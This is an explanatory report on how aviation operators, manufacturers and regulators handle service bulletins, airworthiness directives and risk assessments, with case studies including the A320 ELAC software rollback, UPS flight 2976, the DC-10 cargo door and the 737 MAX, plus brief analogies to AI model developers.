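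EASA's *FAQ n.136743* explains that the CAMO should assess whether the hazard applies to the airline's own aircraft, given their equipment and how the airline flies them, and whether the proposed work would be effective and reasonable. It need not redo the type certificate holder's safety analysis. It should also consider dangers that other operators have found, even if it has not encountered them itself. A full risk assessment is not always necessary, because many bulletins are unrelated to safety and offer optional equipment or a commercial refit.

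Ideally, the CAMO also records what it decided and why. EASA accepts that the reasons may include a comparison of costs and benefits, so an airline can turn down a safety improvement because it is too expensive for what it would achieve. If the airline turns out to be wrong, the record helps an investigator tell whether it considered the bulletin or never read it.

### Complying with a directive

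A directive leaves no such choice, and anyone who flies an aircraft in breach of one violates American law, as the FAA makes clear.

The CAMO first finds out which of the airline's aircraft the directive covers. If the directive covers the type but not a particular aircraft, the CAMO records the reason. It then issues a work order and schedules the job before the deadline. Afterwards, it records when the workshop released the aircraft and, if the deadline depends on use, how many hours or flights the aircraft had completed. For a repeated inspection, such as the one on the A380's mid-spars, it also records when the next is due. The airline must keep detailed evidence of compliance for at least 36 months while the aircraft is in service, and longer if no equivalent newer record has replaced it. The authority may ask to see the records at any time.

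Airlines need to take particular care when turning a directive into a work order. If an airline's engineers misread the spacing of some clamps or the direction of a bolt, the mechanics may follow the work order and repeat the error on every aircraft in the fleet. All the work will then be signed off, even though none of the aircraft comply. The airline may be right that the difference is harmless, but it cannot decide that for itself, because doing something similar to what the directive requires is not compliance.

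An airline can ask for permission to depart from an airworthiness directive. In the United States, anyone may propose an *alternative method of compliance* to the FAA, or a change in the time allowed, but must show that the proposal gives an acceptable level of safety. An airline might need this if an earlier repair covers the place that the directive tells it to inspect. European law similarly requires operators to follow the directive unless EASA specifies otherwise. The original order applies until the authority agrees, so an airline can use what it knows about its own aircraft but cannot approve its own exception.

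### Reporting back

Operators supply much of the information that the type certificate holder and the authorities act on. Under Part-M, whoever is responsible for an aircraft's airworthiness has 72 hours, except in exceptional circumstances, to report any condition they identify that endangers flight safety. The report goes to the authority in the State of Registry, the authority in the operator's state if different, and the company responsible for the design. If a contractor finds the problem, it must also tell the owner, the operator and the CAMO. A further report follows once the person or organisation has decided how to prevent a recurrence.

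In maintenance, EASA normally limits these reports to serious findings, such as a serious crack or corrosion in the structure, or an emergency system that fails a scheduled test. Nobody has to report routine wear such as worn tyres, but the holder mostly hears about the bad cases unless a directive makes airlines report every result, as the A380 directives did.

American airlines that fly twin-engine aircraft far from an airport must report certain events within 96 hours, including unplanned engine shutdowns and diversions because of a mechanical fault. They must then investigate the cause and submit their findings and a correction that the FAA accepts. They also calculate their rate of engine shutdowns over the past twelve months. The figure that triggers a full review depends on how far from an airport they may fly:

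| Approved flying time from a diversion airport | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours that trigger a review |
|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 |
| Over 120 and up to 180 minutes (207 in the North Pacific) | 0.03 |
| Beyond that | 0.02 |

These figures are looser than the world-fleet limits for type certificate holders, such as 0.02 for flights up to 180 minutes from an airport. One shutdown can sharply raise a small airline's rate. If an airline has four twin-engine aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year, it accumulates 32,000 engine hours, and one shutdown gives it a rate of about 0.031, which is enough to require a review on a 180-minute route. The airline has to look for a common cause and report within 30 days, but one shutdown is weak evidence that it maintains its engines badly. The type certificate holder can judge the engine's reliability much better because it has figures from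 every airline.

### Leased aircraft

Leasing can make it harder to tell who the operator is. Under a *dry lease*, an airline rents only the aircraft. The airline provides the crew, flies the aircraft under its own operating certificate, and is the operator. Emirates' leases of six A380s from a bank's investment structure were presumably dry leases, since an investment structure has no pilots to provide.

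Under a *wet lease*, one company supplies an airline with an aircraft and crew, and usually with maintenance and insurance. An airline may use a wet lease to cover a busy summer or replace an aircraft that is out of service. Although the airline sells the tickets and its name may be on the fuselage, the supplier normally flies the aircraft under its own certificate and remains the operator. It therefore keeps the duty to maintain the aircraft and comply with directives. A frontier developer that runs its own model and sells access to it is in some ways closer to this supplier than to Airbus, because it controls the working system as well as the design.

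When an aircraft is leased, the documents must show who is responsible for it. Under the current European rule, the owner's responsibilities pass to the lessee if the registration document names the lessee or if the transfer is "detailed in the leasing contract". EASA's proposed amendment would state more clearly that the contract must set out the transfer of responsibilities. Without that, the owner and the lessee could each believe that the other was responsible for maintenance.

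American regulators treat whoever has *operational control*, meaning the authority to start, conduct or end a flight, as the operator. A company that supplies the aircraft and crew and decides whether they fly is still the operator even if it calls the contract a dry lease.

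## How a failure in service becomes a mandatory order

A pilot's or mechanic's report usually concerns one aircraft, and the airline can deal with it by repairing that aircraft. The report leads to an airworthiness directive only if the regulator decides that the fault is dangerous and that other aircraft are likely to have or develop it. To make that decision and set a deadline, the regulator needs a rough estimate of how many accidents the fault would cause without a directive.

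### From a report to an investigation

After an operator reports a problem and the type certificate holder proposes what to do, EASA reviews the data, may ask for changes, and issues a directive once it agrees on the action. EASA may receive reports of the same fault from several companies.

The FAA's order *Monitor Safety/Analyze Data* (2023) established the current version of the procedure of the same name, which FAA staff use to identify safety issues and manage risk throughout a product's life. A case may begin with a holder's report under section 21.3, an airline's report of a mechanical difficulty, or an accident investigation.

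An FAA engineer then looks for similar events. In an invented example from the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, a manufacturer reports that a short-circuited capacitor made a control unit for the passenger entertainment system smoke and spark. The engineer finds eight other short circuits on the same model. In the latest case, the capacitor burned through a container that should have stopped a fire from spreading.

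A broken entertainment system is not dangerous in itself, so the engineer has to work out how a short circuit could kill people. The short circuit could start a fire above the cabin ceiling, where the crew could not reach it, and the fire could bring down the aircraft. The manufacturer can help with the analysis because it has the design data and knows how many hours the fleet has flown.

Tracing these steps also helps in choosing a correction, because the best one may not involve the part that failed first. The manufacturer in the example designs a replacement circuit board, but a container that could withstand the heat might also have prevented the accident.

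### Estimating the number of accidents

The basic calculation is a multiplication:

**Expected accidents = fleet hours × rate of the condition × probability that it ends in an accident**

Suppose that 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, or 3 million hours in total. A dangerous condition arises once in 10 million hours, and one case in ten ends in an accident. The expected number of accidents is 0.03 a year, or 0.6 if the fleet flies for another 20 years. If the accidents are independent, there is about a 45% chance of at least one in that time.

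Suppose that airlines fit a correction at an even pace over two years. The average aircraft flies for one year before it is corrected, so the expected number of accidents during the work is 0.03. The correction has removed 95% of the risk. However, if the manufacturer takes a year to design it, the whole fleet flies uncorrected for that year. This adds as much risk as the two years of fitting, so the expected number of accidents doubles to 0.06.

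An airline with twenty of these aircraft would see the condition about once in 167 years, while a case would occur somewhere in the whole fleet roughly every three years, so the estimate depends on reports from every operator. A similar estimate for an AI model would require both the number of uses and the number of failures, and a developer whose customers run their own copies may not know either number.

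### The FAA's risk method

For large transport aircraft, the FAA uses a more detailed version of this calculation called TARAM. It published a draft of a new handbook in March 2025, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025), a notice from a trade association for makers of aircraft parts. The draft would replace an edition from 2011. If a part fails at random, regardless of its age, the formula is:

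**Fleet risk = F × U × N × T × CP × FIR × EO**

- **F** is how often the condition occurs per flight hour.
- **U** is the number of hours each aircraft flies per day.
- **N** is the number of aircraft.
- **T** is the number of days over which the FAA is calculating the risk.
- **CP** is the probability that the condition leads to a particular kind of accident.
- **FIR**, the fatal injury ratio, is the share of the people exposed who would die in such an accident, based on past ones.
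- **EO** is the number of people exposed.

The first five terms give the expected number of accidents, as in the simpler formula, and the last two convert that number into expected deaths. For aircraft with fewer than 150 people exposed, the FAA leaves out the last term and counts "weighted events" instead of deaths. An accident that kills everyone aboard counts as one event, and one that kills half of them counts as half an event.

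The FAA also calculates the risk to an individual for each hour of flight, since a small fleet could have a low total even if each flight were very dangerous. It repeats both calculations for the period during which airlines would be making the correction. The draft gives these guidelines:

| What the FAA estimates | Guideline |
|---|---|
| Total risk over the fleet's remaining life, without a mandatory correction | 3 deaths, or 0.02 weighted events |
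| Individual risk of death per flight hour, without a mandatory correction | 1 in 10 million |
| Total risk while the correction is under way | 3 deaths, or 0.02 weighted events |
| The same, when the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic accident to a passenger flight | 1 death, or 0.0067 weighted events |
| Individual risk per flight hour at which to consider urgent action | 1 in 1 million |
| Individual risk per flight hour above which passenger service should stop | 1 in 100,000 |

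The stricter figures for a second accident fit the FAA's situation after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, in 2018.

In the entertainment-system example, nine short circuits in 8.64 million flight hours give a rate of about one per million hours. One of the nine burned through its container. The engineer assumes that one burn-through in twenty would start an uncontrollable fire, and that nine such fires in ten would cause a crash. Multiplying these three fractions gives a probability of 0.005 that a short circuit ends in a crash. A crash would kill 68% of the people aboard, based on past evidence.

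The manufacturer expects an average of 335 of these aircraft to fly 2.1 hours a day for another 33 years. That much flying would produce about nine more short circuits and 0.03 weighted events, above the guideline of 0.02. The individual risk is 3.5 deaths per billion flight hours, far below the guideline of 100. The FAA concludes that the fault appears to need a directive, issued after the usual public notice.

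Each aircraft in the example carries 78 people, so the expected number of deaths is 2.3. If the FAA used the three-death guideline for all aircraft, this fault would fall below it just because the aircraft is small. The two guidelines are equivalent for an aircraft carrying 150 people, and using weighted events prevents passengers on smaller aircraft from getting less protection.

The result depends heavily on guesses. One burned container is very little evidence for a probability of one in nine, and one fire in twenty burn-throughs is a judgement. If the engineer had assumed one in forty, the total would have been 0.015, below the guideline.

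#### Parts that wear out

Metal fatigue requires a different calculation because an old wing is more likely to crack than a new one. For this the FAA uses a *Weibull distribution*, a formula for how the chance of failure changes with age. The share of parts that will have failed by age *t* is:

**F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/η)^β]**

Here η is the age by which about 63% of the parts would have failed, and β indicates how steeply the failure rate rises with age. If β is 1, the rate is the same at every age. The FAA recommends a β of 4 for aluminium structure, so the failure rate at 40,000 flights is eight times the rate at 20,000.

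The engineer uses this formula to calculate each aircraft's chance of failing in the coming period, given its present age, and adds up the results for the fleet. The engineer must then multiply that total by the chance that nobody will notice the crack in time. In the FAA's example of cracks in a cargo aircraft's wing spar, ground staff found all three cracks because fuel was leaking. The engineer estimates that one crack in twenty would escape notice.

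The FAA recommends checking such an analysis against history. If the same assumptions predict more than 0.5 accidents in the years already flown, and there have been none, the draft treats the estimate as probably too pessimistic. This seems hasty, because even if 0.5 is the correct expected number, there is a 61% chance of having had no accidents. A clean record is therefore only weak evidence that the danger is lower than estimated.

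Under the draft, engineers should also use their best estimates rather than deliberately cautious ones, because exaggerated risks could divert the agency's limited resources. If an estimate is very uncertain, they should try higher and lower values. EASA, by contrast, recommends "reasonably cautious assumptions". The FAA's approach makes problems easier to compare, but the outcome depends more on how decision-makers treat the uncertainty.

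According to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), neither the handbook nor the FAA order then in force explained how to account for uncertainty when deciding what to do. The National Academies also learned that the FAA had only one recognised expert on the method, and recommended that it designate several within six months. The FAA has since addressed uncertainty in a revised procedure, *Order 8110.107B Chg 1*.

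### The decision that an aircraft is unsafe

In the United States, the FAA takes the case to its Corrective Action Review Board. The board decides whether an unsafe condition exists and whether it requires a directive. If so, the FAA division responsible for that kind of aircraft starts work on the directive.

The risk guidelines neither oblige the board to act nor prevent it from acting. The FAA wants risk to be the main consideration, but the board may consider other factors and how much confidence it has in the figures. *PS-AIR-25-05-R1*, the FAA's draft policy statement on the method, likewise treats the risk assessment as one factor among several. Engines have separate guidance.

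EASA's rules require it to issue a directive if it finds an unsafe condition that results from a deficiency in an aircraft and is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft.

EASA needs factual evidence from service, analysis or tests to find a condition unsafe, but it does not have to wait for an accident. A condition is unsafe if it could kill people or greatly reduce the crew's ability to cope, unless the probability of that happening is within the limit that applied when the regulator approved the design. It is also unsafe if people on the ground face an unacceptable risk of serious injury, or if equipment meant to help people survive an accident does not work. Defects in emergency equipment often lead to a directive because a fire detector, for example, may have failed long before anyone needs it.

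Because experience may disprove the assumptions behind an approval, the holder cannot end the discussion by proving that the aircraft met every certification requirement.

### How long an aircraft may fly before the correction

Grounding every affected aircraft would remove the risk immediately, but EASA says such groundings are extremely rare. It must also consider the harm of withdrawing air services. EASA first looks for measures that reduce the danger in the meantime, such as inspections, crew instructions or route restrictions. It then judges whether the proposed deadline is short enough given the remaining risk.

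EASA's guidance derives the deadline from a target for large aeroplanes of no more than one catastrophic accident for technical reasons in 10 million flight hours. Over a life of 60,000 hours, this allows each aircraft an expected 0.006 accidents. EASA assigns three-quarters of that to the basic design and keeps one quarter, or 0.0015, for defects that come to light later. It assumes that an aircraft may have ten such defects during its life, so each may use up 0.00015. Dividing this by the hourly risk gives the average time available for correcting the defect:

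| Estimated accidents per flight hour caused by the defect | Average hours until correction | Time at 3,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in 100 million | 3,750 | 15 months |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,500 | 6 months |
| 5 in 10 million | 300 | 6 weeks |
| 1 in 1 million | 150 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 15 | Return to base |

These are averages for the fleet, so some aircraft can wait longer if others go first. The averages alone could allow too much risk, so two further limits apply. Passengers should not fly if the defect adds a risk greater than two accidents per million hours, twenty times the target, even if the fleet could be corrected within a day or two. EASA then sees grounding as the only alternative, possibly with specially authorised flights to bring empty aircraft home. The probability of an accident anywhere in the affected fleet during the correction must also not exceed 0.1.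 This second limit is the stricter one when more than about 670 aircraft each use their full allowance.

A company also may not make a risk look smaller by including aircraft it knows to be sound. If only 50 aircraft in a fleet of 500 have the faulty part, the company must assign all the risk to those 50. It may spread the risk across the fleet only if nobody knows which aircraft have the part.

For the invented fleet of 1,000 aircraft, the American and European guidelines give quite different deadlines. Suppose each aircraft carries 150 people, 68% of whom would die in an accident. If left uncorrected, the fault would cause an expected 61 deaths over 20 years, above the FAA's guideline of three. Fitting the correction evenly over two years would reduce this to about three, but only if the work began immediately. The FAA also counts the time needed to design the correction and write the directive,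 so a year's preparation would bring the total to about six.

EASA's method would allow more time. The risk of one accident in 100 million hours is below the lowest figure in its table, and extending the table would allow five years on average. The limit of 0.1 accidents for the whole fleet reduces this to about three years and four months. The FAA's guideline is stricter here because three expected deaths correspond to 0.03 accidents when each accident kills about 100 people.

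Neither authority intends these figures as targets. The FAA wants airlines to correct an unacceptable risk as soon as reasonably practical, given the supply of parts and normal maintenance schedules. EASA calls its method a starting point for judgement and says nobody should use it to delay action that could be taken sooner without being very expensive or disruptive. EASA permits comparing the cost of a correction with the cost of a possible accident, but cost cannot justify a significant long-term breach of the safety target.

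### Issuing and revising the order

The FAA normally publishes a proposed rule, considers comments, and then issues the final rule. If the danger is too urgent to wait for comments, the FAA can adopt a rule immediately and invite them afterwards. It can also send an emergency directive directly to registered owners and operators, who must comply as soon as they receive it. The FAA later publishes the emergency directive as a rule so that it applies to everyone.

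The regulator can replace a directive if inspections reveal that more aircraft have the fault, as they did with the A380, or if airlines find an instruction unclear. EASA also uses its directives to invite reports of similar failures in aircraft or parts that the directives do not cover, including replacement parts from other manufacturers.

### Reversing a software update on the A320

The process can be very fast. On 30 October 2025, the nose of an Airbus A320 dropped without a command from the pilots. The aircraft was operating JetBlue flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark, according to Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family*. The autopilot stayed on, the aircraft briefly lost a little height, and the rest of the flight was uneventful.

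Airbus suspected the elevator aileron computer, or ELAC, which helps control the movable surfaces on the tail and wings. According to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*, Airbus's analysis suggested that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls needed. AeroMorning reported that the problem affected one type of ELAC running software version L104, but not the same computer with earlier software. EASA later confirmed that a software update had introduced the weakness.

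On 28 November, 29 days after the flight, Airbus sent operators an alert with instructions for correcting the fault. EASA issued an emergency directive the same day. From 29 November, airlines had to correct each affected aircraft before its next flight, although they could fly it up to three times without passengers to reach a place where the work could be done. The fault could do much more harm than it had on the JetBlue flight, because the computer could move the elevator, the surface that pitches the nose up or down, enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

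Most airlines could solve the problem by going back to the previous software. This took a few hours at most and could be done between flights, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*, but older aircraft needed a hardware change. The affected computers came in two versions, and only one could load new software, which probably explains the difference.

Airbus (2025) announced that by 1 December, three days after the order, fewer than 100 of the roughly 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the work. Airlines could move so quickly because they did not have to wait for Airbus to design and test something new. A developer that withdraws a faulty update to an AI model would be doing something similar, but Airbus could not make the change remotely, so airlines had to replace the software or the computer on each aircraft.

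The regulators acted before they were certain of the cause. Their evidence was one brief event and a preliminary assessment by Airbus, which identified the computer as a "possible contributing factor". EASA used the same words in its replacement directive more than seven months later. One event could probably not support a precise estimate of risk, but waiting for a better estimate would have made little sense when the correction was quick and the possible result was the loss of an aircraft.

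Airbus updated the alert twice by 29 November to clarify which aircraft were affected, and in December it issued service bulletins for replacing the computers. EASA held a two-week consultation on a new directive in April 2026 and issued it on 8 July. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) kept the original requirement but also allowed airlines to install other suitable computers. It required amendments to the flight manuals of the affected aircraft within seven days of the directive taking effect.

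### Adopting another country's directive

EASA's A320 order did not bind aircraft registered in the United States, so the FAA sent its own emergency directive to known American owners and operators on 28 November, the same day as EASA. EASA had notified the FAA of the unsafe condition under an agreement, and the FAA determined that the condition was likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design.

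The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) required operators to follow the technical requirements in EASA's directive, with a few stated differences. For example, it left out one A320 model that the FAA had never certified, and applied American rules to flights made to reach a repair base. Operators could also ask the FAA, rather than EASA, to approve another way of complying.

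The FAA published the directive on 5 January 2026 to make it binding on people who had not received it directly. It covered 2,007 American aircraft, about 550 of which had a configuration that might need the correction. The agency estimated that each of these would need three hours of labour, at a cost of $255, but had no reliable figure for parts. The estimate also excluded airlines' lost income from cancelled flights.

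A security problem on Bombardier business jets took much longer to follow the same steps. On 15 January 2025, Transport Canada, the authority for the country where Bombardier designs the aircraft, ordered owners of two models to install locks on network interfaces to prevent unauthorised connections. The FAA sent a corresponding directive to known American owners and operators in July 2025. It published the directive for everyone in February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026).

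The FAA estimated that the order affected 1,313 aircraft registered in the United States and would cost $887 per aircraft, or about $1.2 million in total. The published deadline was 4 September 2026, almost twenty months after Canada's order. Known owners had been bound since July 2025, so the delay in publication mattered mainly for anyone the FAA had not reached. Even so, low cost and an agreed solution did not guarantee a quick correction. The case also shows that an unsafe condition can be an opening for an intruder, even if no part has failed.

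When a foreign order is less urgent, the FAA can consult the public before adopting it. In March 2025, Transport Canada issued a directive after several reports of cracks in De Havilland DHC-8 turboprops. The FAA then proposed a rule and invited comments, as it would for a similar problem in an American aircraft.

The authority in the State of Design is responsible for the continued safety of the type worldwide, but the FAA does not have to accept its conclusions. The FAA can require a substantially different correction, set a different deadline, or decide not to act. It treats any of these as unilateral action and expects its engineers to support the decision with their own risk analysis, which can also help the two authorities settle the disagreement.

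## Accidents in which the division of duties failed

When several companies share responsibility for an aircraft, each depends on what the others tell it. Before a UPS cargo aircraft crashed in November 2025, nearly every step from the first report of a fault to its correction went wrong, although UPS says it followed every maintenance programme Boeing and the FAA required.

### UPS flight 2976

On 4 November 2025, a UPS MD-11 freighter took off from Louisville, Kentucky, for Honolulu. As its nose came up, the left engine and its pylon, the structure that joins engine to wing, tore away from the wing. The aircraft climbed to only about 30 feet, struck a warehouse roof and crashed into an industrial area, according to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates American air accidents. All three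 pilots and twelve people on the ground died.

#### The part that broke

Each MD-11 pylon has two lugs (pieces of metal with a hole through them) at its rear, one behind the other. The holes hold a single spherical bearing, a ball inside a steel ring called the race. A bolt through the ball fastens the lugs to a bracket under the wing.

The race on the accident aircraft had split into two rings. Investigators found that fatigue cracks had started at the edge of a grease groove on the inside of the race, around the groove's entire circumference. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*, fatigue accounted for about 75% of the broken surface, and the remaining metal had snapped under load.

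A broken race can change how the two lugs share the load. On flight 2976 the lugs had also developed fatigue cracks, and both broke just after the nose lifted, when the tension on them was highest. Boeing had calculated that if one lug failed, the other would hold the engine on, according to Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026). Designers often rely on a backup part, but it gives much less protection when one fault can damage both parts.

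#### Ten earlier failures

McDonnell Douglas designed the MD-11, and Boeing acquired the type when it bought the company in 1997. During the aircraft's development, the pylon's supplier had classified the lugs as structure whose failure could be catastrophic, but not the bearing between them. This may help explain why Boeing's engineers later treated a broken bearing race as a minor problem.

Boeing first learned of a broken bearing race in 2002. The forward lug on that aircraft had bent, leaving a gap of 0.032 inches between the tops of the two lugs. Boeing recommended replacing the bearing immediately and the whole rear mount at the next heavy maintenance visit. Investigators found no evidence that Boeing had reviewed the case under its formal process for safety problems in service, and Boeing no longer has its analysis of it. EASA's advice to keep every safety report applies to this case.

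In September 2007 a maintenance company found another broken race, on an aircraft that had made only 6,058 flights. This time a lug had cracked, and the crack was too large for mechanics to smooth out. Boeing took the case to its internal safety review board, which concluded that it was "not a safety issue". Boeing told the FAA that its analysis showed that a lug crack would hardly grow, and that the assembly would hold even if one lug failed. It also argued that mechanics would catch a broken race during two routine visual inspections, each done every 60 months and alternating so that someone would look at the mount every 30 months.

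The argument about inspections did not hold for the aircraft that crashed, because UPS's programme allowed more than twice as long between inspections as Boeing had assumed in 2007. UPS required both inspections every 72 months, and mechanics had last completed them on 28 October 2021, four years before the accident.

The FAA may also not have known the most important fact about the 2007 case, that the lug had actually cracked. Melanie Violette, an FAA technical adviser, testified that Boeing's process for reporting safety problems had not included this information, and she thought the decision might well have been different if it had. Boeing did cite an analysis of lug cracks to the FAA, but the FAA could not have learned from a calculation of crack growth that a mechanic had found a crack.

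The NTSB eventually identified ten earlier failures of these bearings on other MD-11s. Boeing had received reports of seven and the FAA of four, but only two had been reported to both. Neither had a report of the most recent failure, on a FedEx aircraft in December 2022. Even the cases in the FAA's database were hard to connect because operators used inconsistent part names and codes, according to AVweb's *NTSB*, a report on the first day of the investigators' hearing.

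Boeing put only two of the failures through its formal safety process, and it treated the later one as an extension of the 2007 case. Under current procedures the two would be separate cases, which could prompt the FAA to start its own review. Scott Hirsch, a Boeing director, testified that he could not explain how his predecessors had decided which failures to report, but that all the failures would be reportable today.

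Even complete reporting might not have been enough. Boeing sends the FAA about 4,000 safety reports a year. About half concern potential safety issues, and 50 to 100 lead to airworthiness directives. Ten broken bearings in two decades would have been easy to miss among so many reports, unless someone had pointed out that the lugs were being damaged too.

#### What Boeing told the airlines

Boeing sent operators a service letter about the bearings in May 2008 and a revised one in February 2011. Service letters are the less formal kind of notice. In the first letter, Boeing described a single incident, left out the cracked lug, and said that existing inspections were enough to detect a broken race.

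By 2011 Boeing knew of four failures on three aircraft. In each case the crack had started at the groove, and the broken pieces had moved out beyond the surface of the lugs, where a mechanic could see them. Boeing nevertheless told operators that such a failure would not endanger a flight, and again did not mention damage to the lugs.

Boeing had by then designed a new bearing without the groove. It recommended that operators fit the new bearing whenever they found an old one unserviceable but, as FlightGlobal noted, did not prohibit them from fitting another of the original design. It also added a check for protruding races to the MD-11 maintenance manual.

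The manual describes how to do a task, while a separate *maintenance planning document* lists the tasks an airline should schedule and how often. Boeing never added the new check to the planning document. UPS reviewed both letters and updated its manual but did not schedule the check. ST Engineering San Antonio Aerospace, which maintained UPS's MD-11s, said that UPS required its mechanics to look for corrosion but not for signs of a failed bearing, according to Insurance Journal's *UPS Never Required Detailed Inspection of Part That Failed in Louisville Crash* (2026). One of the company's mechanics said to investigators about the 2011 letter, "I have never heard of that until now", according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Says UPS Didn't Act After 2011 Boeing Letter on Defect* (2026).

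#### The positions of UPS and Boeing

UPS argues that it acted as a reasonable operator would on the information it had. Boeing had said the failure was not dangerous and the existing inspections were sufficient, and had left the planning document unchanged. UPS took this to mean it needed no additional tasks. Its quality assurance director, Shannon Deckard, testified that the airline would have been more concerned if it had known about the damage to the lugs.

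UPS also doubts that the new check would have prevented the crash. It cites testimony that a race can fail without visibly moving, and says the aircraft's maintenance records showed no evidence that the bearing had moved, according to Fox Business' *UPS says Boeing guidance led carrier not to adopt enhanced MD-11 inspections* (2026).

Boeing responds that it based its 2008 decision on the information available at the time. It recommended a better inspection and supplied a procedure for it. Boeing describes its manuals and planning documents as recommendations that operators use to develop their own programmes, and says that operators are responsible for maintaining their fleets in coordination with regulators.

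Boeing is right that American law makes the airline primarily responsible for its aircraft. But UPS could hardly have tested the claim that one lug would hold the engine, because doing so required the manufacturer's structural analysis.

UPS has a weaker case for ignoring the inspection itself. One of the failures that led to the 2011 letter happened on a UPS aircraft. UPS mechanics already inspected the mount, so checking for a protruding race would probably have added little work. The maintenance company recalls that Boeing called the inspection intervals sufficient but also said that changes to the bearing inspection "were warranted". Both statements can be true if Boeing wanted mechanics to inspect just as often but look for something new. An engineer who had read that the failure was harmless could easily have missed this distinction.

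#### The inspection that Boeing postponed

The lugs were also due for a more thorough examination, using methods that can find cracks invisible to the eye. The holder's instructions made this examination mandatory, so UPS could not have skipped it. The first was originally due at 19,900 flights, and the accident aircraft had made 21,043.

In 2014, however, Boeing asked the FAA to raise the threshold to 29,260 flights for 104 important structural parts, including the lugs. The change would let airlines combine more major maintenance tasks and return aircraft to service sooner. Boeing supported the request with a fatigue calculation from the original certification, although a mechanic had already found a cracked lug at 6,058 flights. The FAA, which relies heavily on the applicant's own analysis in such cases, approved the request.

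Under the old threshold, UPS would have had to examine the lugs at least 1,143 flights before the crash. Whether mechanics would have found anything depends on when the cracks began, but this examination was better suited to finding them than any of the visual checks.

#### After the crash

UPS stopped flying its MD-11s on 7 November 2025, partly on Boeing's recommendation. The next day the FAA prohibited all MD-11 flights until operators had inspected the aircraft and corrected any problems. On 14 November it extended the order to the DC-10, the older aircraft from which McDonnell Douglas developed the MD-11. Inspectors found broken races on three of UPS's 26 remaining MD-11s and a displaced race on one DC-10.

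UPS retired its MD-11 fleet. FedEx resumed MD-11 flights in May 2026 after the FAA approved Boeing's plan, which requires airlines to replace the bearings every 4,000 flights. Boeing has also changed its process for reviewing safety problems that arise in service.

The NTSB held a hearing on 19 and 20 May 2026. Board member John DeLeeuw said of the earlier failures, "We had something here, we just didn't do anything about it" (Air Data News, *NTSB questions why earlier MD-11 pylon failures did not prevent fatal UPS*). In closing the hearing, the NTSB chair (2026) hoped to have the final report ready by May 2027. On the first anniversary of the crash, the board was still investigating and had not determined a probable cause (LEX18, *Louisville marks one year since deadly UPS flight crash that killed 15*, 2026).

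Any division of the blame is therefore provisional. Jeff Guzzetti, who investigated accidents for both the NTSB and the FAA, thinks that Boeing, UPS, the FAA and the maintenance company all had some part in the accident. On the evidence so far, Boeing's judgement in 2007 did the most damage, because so many later decisions rested on it: Boeing sent a letter rather than an urgent bulletin, UPS decided that it need not act, and the FAA had less reason to question the later inspection. The gaps in reporting then made the mistake harder to discover.

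### The DC-10 cargo door

With the cargo door of the DC-10, the regulator knew about the danger almost two years before it killed anyone.

The rear cargo door opened outwards, so only its latches kept the air pressure inside from pushing it off in flight. An electric motor closed the latches, and a baggage handler then closed a handle on the outside of the door. The handle was supposed to move only if the latches had closed fully, but the mechanism could bend, so a handler who pushed hard enough could shut the handle even when the latches were not fully closed.

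On 12 June 1972 the cargo door blew off American Airlines flight 96 near Windsor, Ontario. As air rushed out of the hold, the higher pressure in the cabin above broke part of the floor, damaging the control cables beneath it. The pilots still landed in Detroit, and everyone survived.

The NTSB recommended that the FAA require a change making it physically impossible to close the handle unless the latches were secure. It also recommended requiring vents between the cabin and the hold, so that the floor would not collapse if a door failed anyway. FAA staff began preparing an airworthiness directive, but the agency's head, John Shaffer, agreed by telephone with the president of McDonnell Douglas's Douglas division that the company would correct the door through service bulletins instead.

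Two weeks after the Windsor accident, Dan Applegate, an engineer at the subcontractor Convair, warned his managers in a memorandum that more doors would come open in the next twenty years. He expected that this would usually destroy the aircraft. Convair did not pass the warning to McDonnell Douglas, partly because its managers worried about who would have to pay for the changes.

On 3 March 1974 the same door blew off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 shortly after it left Paris. The floor collapsed, the pilots lost control, and all 346 people aboard died. The manufacturer had recorded the door as modified at its factory before delivery, but workers had not fitted a support plate that would have stopped the mechanism from bending. The FAA then made changes to the door mandatory.

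The main failure was in oversight, since the FAA understood the danger and had the power to order a correction. A directive on the door alone might not have saved the Turkish aircraft, because the airline could have relied on the same false factory record to show that it had complied. An order to vent the floor, as the NTSB had recommended, would have given passengers some protection even without the door modification.

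### The Boeing 737 MAX

The operators of the 737 MAX did not know about a system that could push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle more like earlier 737s. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to lower the nose. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time and could activate repeatedly if that sensor was wrong.

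Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual with the FAA's agreement. This helped the company avoid expensive simulator training, which could have made the aircraft less attractive to airlines. The FAA specialists who set the training requirements did not know that Boeing had extended MCAS to operate at low speeds. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived these specialists.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push down the nose of Lion Air flight 610 repeatedly until the aircraft crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. There were also mistakes on the operator's side. A workshop in Florida had calibrated the sensor wrongly, and the crew of the previous flight, which had the same fault, left important details out of their report. A better repair might have saved that aircraft, but a single bad sensor could still have set off MCAS on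 any other MAX.

Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to add pilot instructions to the flight manual. The instructions did not mention MCAS, which Boeing described to airlines a few days later. Airlines using an AI model would be in a similar position if its developer changed the model's behaviour without telling them, because they could not train their staff for the change or recognise its effects.

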